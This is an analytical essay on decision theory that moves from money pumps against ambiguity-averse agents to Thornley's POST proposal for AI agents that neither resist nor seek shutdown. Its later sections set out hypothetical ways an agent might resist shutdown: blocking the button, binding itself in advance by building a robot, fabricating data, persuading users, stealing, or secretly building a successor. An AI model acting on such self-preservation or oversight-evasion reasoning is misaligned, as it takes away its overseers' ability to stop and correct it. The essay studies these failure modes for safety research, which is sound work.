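Suppose one ticket pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads. Another pays $100 if a ball drawn from an urn is red, and the agent knows only that between 20% and 80% of the balls are red (the rest are black). The heads ticket is worth $50 on average, and the red ticket is worth between $20 and $80, depending on the share of red balls. If the agent prefers one ticket to another only when it is better for every possible share, it prefers neither of these. It still prefers neither when a dollar is added to the red ticket, so by the small-improvement test this is a gap rather than indifference.

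Many people would rather bet on the coin than on red, and would also rather bet on the coin than on black. Economists call this *ambiguity aversion*, and Daniel Ellsberg made it famous in 1961. *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026) gives a medical example. One treatment has a well-established 50% chance of a cure. Two others are untested, but the patient knows that exactly one of them would work. Someone who prefers the established treatment to each of the untested ones is ambiguity-averse.

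No single probability can explain these preferences. Preferring heads to red means treating red as less than 50% likely, and preferring tails to black means treating black as less than 50% likely, but one of the two colors must come up. The preferences do fit *maxmin expected utility*, a cautious rule that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989. Under this rule, the agent values each option at its lowest expected value over the probabilities the agent considers possible. A bet on heads or tails is then worth $50, and a bet on red or black is worth $20. Because the rule gives every option a number, the agent's preferences have no gaps.

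### A reversal the agent can see coming

Elga and Gustafsson's theorem is about agents like this one, whose preferences are complete. To argue against theories with incomplete preferences, such as Levi's and Truman Bewley's, Elga and Gustafsson instead cite Gustafsson's book and his later paper, *A behavioural money-pump argument for completeness*.

The proof assumes that the agent prefers a bet on heads (H) to a bet on red (U), and a bet against H to a bet against U, with the same prizes throughout. It doesn't use probabilities, so it holds however the agent represents its uncertainty.

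It does need a principle called *Learning Elimination*. After learning something, the agent should compare options only by their payoffs in the cases that remain possible. If someone draws a number from 1 to 500 and the agent learns that it was 5 or 18, it should ignore what its tickets would have paid on other numbers. This principle is weaker than it may look, because ambiguity-averse agents can accept it without giving up their aversion. They typically violate the Sure-Thing Principle, but that principle applies *before* the agent learns anything.

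Now suppose the agent will learn whether the coin and the ball "match", meaning heads with red or tails with black.

- If they match, the heads ticket and the red ticket pay the same in every remaining case, so the agent is indifferent between them. It is also indifferent between tails and black.
- If they don't match, red pays exactly when tails does, and black pays exactly when heads does. Because its preferences are complete, the agent either prefers tails to black or finds black at least as good.

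Suppose the agent prefers tails to black after a mismatch. By Learning Elimination, it must then prefer red to heads, since red now pays the same as tails, and heads the same as black. It started out preferring heads to red, but it will find red at least as good after a match and better after a mismatch. Suppose instead that it finds black at least as good as tails after a mismatch. It also finds black at least as good after a match, although it started out preferring tails. In both cases, the agent knows that one of its present preferences will disappear whatever it learns.

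The maxmin agent shows how this can happen. Suppose it treats the coin and the urn as independent and updates each possible probability by Bayes' rule. If the share of red balls is p, a match makes the probability of heads p, and a mismatch makes it 1 - p. The agent began with a 50% probability of heads, but after either piece of news its probabilities range from 20% to 80%. Philosophers and statisticians call this *dilation*. Under the cautious rule, the value of the heads ticket falls from $50 to $20, the same as the value of the red ticket.

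Together, these two valuations are oddly pessimistic because the agent guards against two worst cases that can't both be true. After a match, the worst case for heads is an urn with few red balls, and after a mismatch, it is an urn with many.

### Paying to avoid the news

Elga and Gustafsson add a small fee to turn the reversal into a money pump. The agent holds the heads ticket with a $1 charge attached, which it currently values at $49. It can pay another dollar to stop there, which leaves it with $48. Otherwise it learns whether the coin and the ball match, and can then swap its ticket for a red ticket with no charge.

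The agent foresees that after either piece of news, it would value its own ticket at $19 and the red ticket at $20, and so would swap. Before the news, it values a red ticket at only $20, so it pays the dollar to avoid the news and the offer that follows. It could have kept its ticket without paying by turning down every offer.

This version exploits a sophisticated agent, which predicts its later choices. Another version works on myopic and naive agents. In that version, the agent starts with a red ticket plus $1, swaps it for the heads ticket with the $1 charge, and after the news swaps that for a plain red ticket. It ends up with the ticket it started with, but without the dollar.

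Earlier results reached similar conclusions with stronger assumptions, such as known probabilities for some lotteries or agents that ignore their own future choices. In 2009, Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein described an ambiguity-averse agent making a dominated series of choices, but they thought that sophisticated choice avoids the problem. Elga and Gustafsson's agent is sophisticated and still pays. Their proof also covers agents that seek out ambiguity, and the agent need only expect to choose rationally at points it can reach without first choosing irrationally. The theorem is a strong reply to Ellsberg, who had denied that ambiguity-averse behaviour amounts to "throwing away utility".

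DSM does not protect the maxmin agent. The rule's second condition applies only when the agent is indifferent between options or has a gap between them, and here the agent strictly prefers the red ticket after the news. Resolute choice does protect the agent. By the agent's initial standard, the best plan is to swap after a match and keep the heads ticket after a mismatch, and this plan is worth $49.50. But following it requires the agent to keep the heads ticket after a mismatch, when it would rather exchange it.

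### The same tickets with the gaps left open

An agent that has the same beliefs but no cautious rule doesn't satisfy the theorem's starting conditions, since it has a gap between heads and red. Its plans in this tree have the following values, depending on the share of red balls:

| Plan | 20% red | 80% red |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the extra dollar | $48 | $48 |
| Keep the heads ticket after any news | $49 | $49 |
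| Swap only after a match | $49.50 | $49.50 |
| Swap only after a mismatch | $19.50 | $79.50 |
| Swap after any news | $20 | $80 |

Paying the dollar is worse than keeping the ticket however many red balls there are, so DSM excludes it. The agent may plan to swap only after a match, or to swap whatever the news. Unlike the resolute maxmin agent, it can follow the first plan without acting against a preference, because after a mismatch it has a gap between its ticket and the red one and so has no preference for departing from the plan.

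Part of Petersen's consistency argument carries over to imprecise beliefs, although his theorems don't cover them, because his calculation works for each possible probability function separately. The probability of the news may vary between functions, but as long as it is always positive, it doesn't affect which continuation is better under a given function. So if, under every function, some other continuation is better than the planned one after the news, then under every function some other plan was already better beforehand. This doesn't keep the maxmin agent consistent, because that agent switches from one function to another when the news arrives.

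Elga and Gustafsson's theorem therefore doesn't count against gaps, and it removes one apparently sensible way of filling them. An agent with complete preferences over these tickets can avoid this pump only if it isn't ambiguity averse. It could settle on a single probability for red, say 50%, but its evidence doesn't favor that number over others. With an urn, one might appeal to the symmetry between red and black, but there is no such symmetry in Elga and Gustafsson's other example, the existence of extraterrestrial life.

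### Betting on both colours

Leaving beliefs imprecise causes problems similar to those in the fruit trades. Suppose someone offers the agent the red ticket for $45 and then the black ticket for $45. The expected value of each purchase ranges from a $25 loss to a $35 gain, so the agent may refuse either one on its own. But if it refuses both, it misses a certain profit of $10, since one of the tickets must pay $100. DSM rules out refusing both, so an agent that has turned down red must buy black.

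Each of the remaining plans fits a precise probability for red. Buying only black makes sense if that probability is at most 45%, buying only red if it is at least 55%, and buying both if it is in between. The exchange-rate theorem generalises this. Its weights now apply to the possible probability functions instead of to utility functions, and a weighted average of expected values is the expected value under the averaged probability. An agent that can randomise therefore acts, within any undominated plan, as if it had a precise probability for red.

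DSM also permits refusing both tickets when the later offer is uncertain enough. If the probability that the black ticket will be offered is below 5/7, or about 71%, no plan in the tree beats refusing both. As with the jobs, this exception disappears if the agent can use a random device. An agent that buys red with the same probability that black will be offered, and always buys black when it can, expects a profit whatever the urn contains.

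New information can also create gaps. The agent at first prefers the heads ticket, worth $50, to $45 in cash. Once it learns whether the coin and the ball match, the ticket is worth anywhere between $20 and $80, which creates a gap between the ticket and the cash. If the agent judged each situation afresh, it might take the cash whether or not they match, and so give up $5 on average with no benefit in return. DSM rules out that plan, but it permits taking the cash after a match and keeping the ticket after a mismatch, or the reverse. As with the coin toss over jobs, the agent has to remember what it planned to do if the other result had occurred.

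## Gaps over shutdown time when outcomes are lotteries

Thornley's proposal for AI systems that neither resist nor seek shutdown depends on an agent's preferences between *trajectories*, its possible runs. A trajectory's length is the number of timesteps before shutdown. The agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length and none between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley (2025) calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST) in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*.

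These gaps are larger than the ones in people's preferences. Under POST, the agent has no preference between a short trajectory and a long one, however much either is improved. But the agent usually has to choose between lotteries over trajectories, and POST doesn't settle how it ranks those.

### Leaving the button or blocking it

In Thornley's main example, an agent can leave its shutdown button alone or block it. Blocking costs one unit of utility at the first timestep but makes a second timestep much more likely. The table gives the agent's total utility for each length, with its probability in brackets:

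| | Shutdown after one step | Shutdown after two steps | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 1 (90%) | 1 + 2 = 3 (10%) | 1.2 |
| Block | 0 (10%) | 0 + 2 = 2 (90%) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises its expected total blocks the button. But if we hold the shutdown time fixed, leaving the button alone is better by 1 in both columns.

One lottery *timestep-dominates* another if its expected total is at least as high conditional on shutdown at each possible time, and higher for at least one time. Both lotteries must give some chance to the same shutdown times. Under the principle of Timestep Dominance, the agent prefers the dominating lottery. Resisting shutdown uses up time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goals, so Thornley expects that in most cases leaving the shutdown button alone will timestep-dominate resisting, and the agent will therefore leave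 it alone.

The multi-utility rule doesn't give this result. Take one utility function that adds a bonus of 10 to the shorter runs and another that adds it to the longer runs. Together they produce all the gaps that POST requires in this example:

| | Bonus for shorter runs | Bonus for longer runs |
|---|---|---|
| Leave | 10.2 | 2.2 |
| Block | 2.8 | 10.8 |

The functions rank leaving and blocking differently, so the agent has a gap between them and may block. Smaller bonuses wouldn't help in general, because for POST to hold no matter how much the agent can earn, the set must include arbitrarily large bonuses in both directions. Its functions will then disagree about any action that changes the odds of early shutdown.

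If a utility function ranks some long run above some short one, an agent maximising it will accept a small enough loss to make the long run much more likely. Every completion of the agent's preferences that satisfies expected utility theory therefore violates Timestep Dominance somewhere. So Timestep Dominance is an extra principle, and no single utility function could supply all the missing preferences while satisfying it.

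### Deriving the principle from POST

Thornley's 2025 paper replaces Timestep Dominance with a similar condition called *Neutrality*, which applies to *same-length lotteries*, those that give positive probability to exactly the same lengths. Under Neutrality, the agent chooses one such lottery over another if it weakly prefers the first conditional on each length and strictly prefers it conditional on at least one length.

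Allowing and resisting shutdown count as same-length lotteries even if one leads to early shutdown 99% of the time and the other 1%. Thornley argues that a competent agent will always face choices between same-length lotteries. If it gave some length a probability of zero and updated on evidence in the standard way, no evidence could convince it that its run would have that length. It would also bet against that length on any terms.

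He then extends POST to lotteries, so that the agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries. If two lotteries have no lengths in common, this follows from Negative Dominance, Lederman's principle that preferring one lottery to another requires preferring one of its prizes to one of the other's. Lotteries with some lengths in common are harder. The following six options give dollar amounts over short or long runs, in three equally likely states:

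| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
| L2 | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
| L3 | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
| L4 | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
| L5 | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
| L6 | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

Each option is better than the next in two states, with a gap in the third, and L6 is better than L1 in the same way. An agent that preferred the better option each time would have cyclic preferences. Thornley assumes that an agent with any preferences between partly overlapping lotteries would have them in cases as favourable as these. Because those preferences would be cyclic, he concludes that the agent has no preferences between partly overlapping lotteries.

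The last premise is that an agent with no preference between several lotteries prefers not to give something up to shift probability among them. If a wheel will choose your free ice cream and you have no preference between the flavours, you wouldn't bribe the server to bias the wheel. The agent likewise has no preference between lotteries conditional on different lengths, so it won't give anything up to make some lengths more likely. Together with maximality, this implies that the agent never resists shutdown when resisting is costly in the sense that Neutrality requires.

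This premise is less plausible than the ice cream example suggests. Lederman's consumer would pay a little to shift probability from the current fruit to the two trades, despite the gaps between all three. An 80% chance of the current fruit and a 10% chance of each trade is worth 0.8 on both utility functions, while a 20% chance of the current fruit and a 40% chance of each trade is worth 3.2, so paying to get the second lottery instead of the first hardly seems incompetent. Thornley has a better argument for agents under training. If an agent chooses randomly between two options, its user probably doesn't mind which it picks, so training will tend to discourage it from spending the user's money to influence the result.

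A second worry is that reasoning case by case fails when the agent's choice affects which case arises. In an example that Thornley takes from the philosopher James Joyce, a shady character asks for $10 to protect your parked car. Whether or not your windshield gets smashed, you would prefer to have kept the $10. You should still pay, because paying makes a smashed windshield much less likely. Thornley replies that the $10 buys something you want, since you would rather lose $10 than have a broken windshield. The agent has no such preference for a long run over a short one, so it has no reason to give anything up to make a long run more likely. This reply seems right for an agent that satisfies POST, but it requires the gaps to hold exactly, because even a slight preference for longer runs would give the agent such a reason.

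Researchers have started training agents to have these gaps. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) use a reward function that penalises agents for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length, which encourages them to choose randomly between lengths.

### Ranking the remaining lotteries

Neutrality often doesn't determine which option the agent should choose. Suppose an agent can earn $1 now or invest and earn $3 at the next step, with a 1% chance of shutdown in between. Taking the dollar is better if shutdown comes early, and investing is better if it comes late. A useful agent should invest, so Thornley derives a stronger condition, *Neutrality+*. The agent adds up each lottery's expected utilities conditional on each shutdown time, ignoring how likely each time is, and chooses the lottery with the higher sum. Here it invests, because investing scores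 0 + 3 = 3 and taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2.

The sum needs a common scale for short and long runs, which Thornley sets using a method from Frank Ramsey. If a short run and a long run are equally likely, and the agent doesn't care which one gets an extra dollar, then that dollar counts the same in either. Designers can choose the agent's exchange rate between lengths by training this indifference into it.

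Applied to the investment, Thornley's proof works like this:

1. Compare investing with an even chance of $0 in a short run or $2.50 in a long one. Investing is equally good for short runs and better for long ones, so by Neutrality the agent prefers it, even though the odds of each length differ.
2. Move $1.20 from the long run to the short one. The agent is indifferent between the lottery in step 1 and an even chance of $1.20 in a short run or $1.30 in a long one.
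3. Both amounts are more than $1, so by Neutrality the agent prefers this lottery to taking the dollar.
4. By transitivity, it prefers investing to taking the dollar.

Thornley points out that if every choice in deployment is between same-length lotteries, an agent with Neutrality+ has complete preferences over all the options it will meet there. The gaps shape what the agent learns in training, but in deployment none remain for a money pump or a contract to exploit. The agent's complete ranking still differs from an ordinary expected-utility ranking because it ignores the agent's influence over the length of its run. The agent behaves like an expected-utility maximiser that is certain it has no such influence, although the agent's own beliefs may be accurate.

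This makes the agent reckless. Suppose it can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and it will earn another $100 if it survives to the next step. Honest work makes survival 99% likely, and theft makes it 1% likely. Working yields $100 on average and stealing yields $3, but the agent steals because stealing yields a dollar more whether or not it survives. Thornley argues that any shutdownable agent that cares only about its earnings must do this. The lotteries would be the same if stealing were replaced by getting on with the job, and honest work by spending a dollar's worth of effort to disable the shutdown button. He proposes shutting the agent down and retraining it to care about theft. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* treats reduced performance, which it calls a high "safety tax", as a serious drawback of technical solutions to the shutdown problem.

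### Whether trammelling could reverse the preference

Thornley accepts that agents with gaps undergo some trammelling, which turns gaps into preferences. He thinks this doesn't make them resist shutdown, because trammelling doesn't overturn preferences the agent already has. Under Timestep Dominance, the agent already prefers leaving the shutdown button alone.

The agent has a preferential gap between earning 1 in a short run and earning 0 and then 2 in a long one. A critic could argue indirectly that if trammelling led the agent to prefer the long run, that preference might incline it to block shutdown.

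Thornley answers that the agent would first have to choose between those two trajectories, each guaranteed if chosen, and later between leaving and blocking. Each trajectory is a *sublottery* of one of the later options, or one part of what that option might yield. The agent would have to give the other parts, such as surviving after leaving the button alone, zero probability at the first choice and a positive probability by the second. An agent that updates by conditioning on its evidence can't raise a probability from zero, and a competent agent wouldn't have set it to zero.

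Thornley offered this as new thinking that he wasn't yet confident about. It seems to block the route for trajectories that the agent has considered. But conditioning doesn't cover possibilities the agent never thought of, and Petersen admits that trammelling can occur when options are unforeseen. Even then, the agent would have to give up Timestep Dominance, not merely fill a gap.

The agent might also decide to fill its gaps. Thornley suggests that Timestep Dominance discourages this, since changing one's preferences uses resources and brings no gain conditional on any shutdown time. This gives the agent a reason to keep its gaps, but only while filling them uses resources on balance. If someone pays the agent to fill them, and the payment exceeds whatever it would later spend on influencing its shutdown, Timestep Dominance favours taking the money.

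### A coin toss before the decision

Chance causes more trouble when it comes before the decision to resist. Thornley shows that neutral agents violate Independence, using lotteries that also describe a sequence of choices. A coin toss determines the agent's prospects. On tails, it earns $1 and then nothing over a long run. On heads, it can allow or resist shutdown:

| After heads | Short run | Long run |
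|---|---|---|
| Allow | $1 (80%) | $1 + $5 = $6 (20%) |
| Resist | $1 (20%) | $0 + $5 = $5 (80%) |

Once the coin has landed heads, allowing shutdown is just as good for short runs and better for long ones, so the agent allows it. Before the toss, the agent ranks the plans the other way:

| Plan before the toss | Average in a short run | Average in a long run |
|---|---|---|
| Allow after heads | $1 | $1.83 |
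| Resist after heads | $1 | $2.78 |

A long run can follow either heads or tails. If the agent plans to resist after heads, a larger share of its long runs are the profitable ones, which raises the average profit of a long run. Philosophers call this *managing the news*.

Independence would forbid this reversal. Petersen's theorems for trees with chance nodes assume a way of valuing plans that satisfies Independence, so they don't cover the agent that Thornley wanted to have lasting gaps. In this tree, an agent that allows shutdown after heads follows a plan that it ranked strictly below another available plan at the start, so it isn't invulnerable by Petersen's standard.

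Thornley replies that the agent can act on its earlier preference only if it can bind itself in advance, for example by building a robot that will resist on its behalf. Building such a robot takes resources, and if it takes enough, Neutrality+ rules it out. The method that uses the fewest resources will probably also be done openly, so people can notice it and shut the agent down.

But the same paper relies on resolute choice to protect the agent from money pumps, and a resolute agent sticks to its plans without a robot. Suppose resisting costs an extra 50 cents after heads, whatever the length of the run. Once the coin has landed, allowing shutdown is better for both lengths. Before the toss, however, if a dollar counts equally in short and long runs, the plan to resist scores about $3.06 under Neutrality+ and the plan to allow scores about $2.83. A resolute agent would therefore plan to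 resist and do so, whereas an agent that reconsiders at each step, or one that reasons backwards from the end of the tree, would allow shutdown. Thornley therefore needs an agent that sticks to its plans when it trades but not when it has planned to resist shutdown.

### When resisting costs little or nothing

Timestep Dominance keeps an agent from resisting shutdown only if resisting makes the agent worse off for some trajectory length and better off for none. Sometimes resisting doesn't make the agent worse off for any length. One commenter imagined a very persuasive model that could finish a sentence in two equally useful ways, one of which would make the user more reluctant to press the shutdown button. Thornley replied that the agent would have no preference between the two and would choose randomly, so over many such sentences it wouldn't reliably delay shutdown. He hopes people can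 arrange for resistance to leave the agent at least slightly worse off.

Resisting shutdown can also take fewer resources than allowing it. Fabricating data may take less work than gathering it, and defending a button under attack may take more resources than abandoning it. If fabricating data leaves the agent with more resources for its goals whatever the shutdown time, Timestep Dominance requires the agent to do it. An agent may also block its button by accident, for example by building a factory on top of it. Thornley proposes guarding against accidents by providing several independent ways to shut the agent down.

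In other cases, resisting shutdown is worse for one run length and better for another. Suppose that resisting and surviving would be good evidence that the agent is powerful, so that it expects to earn 10 in a long run after resisting and 3 after allowing shutdown. In a short run, it still earns 0 after resisting and 1 after allowing. Neutrality doesn't settle the choice. If short and long runs are on the same scale, resisting scores 10 and allowing scores 4 under Neutrality+, so the agent resists.

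Thornley responds that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power. In his example, a feeble attempt is worth 11 in a long run and raises the chance of survival only from 10% to 10.01%. The agent prefers it to a serious attempt, and people can still shut the agent down.

That reply doesn't work when secrecy is useful in itself. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, described an agent that wants paperclips and secretly builds a successor to make them. If the agent survives long enough to finish, it is better off having built in secret, because people who knew about the successor would fight it. Building openly therefore doesn't timestep-dominate building secretly. Thornley answered that if people see the project and don't stop it, they are probably willing to cooperate. Greenblatt thought it very unclear why people would fail to act in such an unlikely situation,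 and the agent's choice depends on that reason.

Another critic objected that Thornley's rule permits harmless choices in cases like these but doesn't require them. Suppose an action greatly improves the agent's prospects in short runs and slightly worsens them in long ones. Neutrality allows the agent to refuse, but safety depends on what the agent actually chooses, and the critic doubted that it would refuse. The critic argued that someone with a gap between A and B would surely swap an even chance of A or B for an even chance of A plus a billion dollars or B minus one dollar.

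They would be right to swap. The odds of A and B don't change, so the multi-utility rule supports the swap as long as a dollar counts about equally in both cases. Neutrality+ supports it too. The example therefore doesn't count against preference gaps, but it shows how much depends on agents never being able to get a swap this favorable by resisting shutdown.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, rule out such trade-offs. They give the shutdown instruction *lexical priority*, so that no gain on the task, however large, can outweigh disobeying it. Their approach gives up continuity, the assumption that a large enough gain can always make up for a small enough risk. Thornley's agent keeps continuity for runs of the same length, so it can still weigh a small loss at one run length against a large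 gain at another, even when the gain comes from resisting shutdown.
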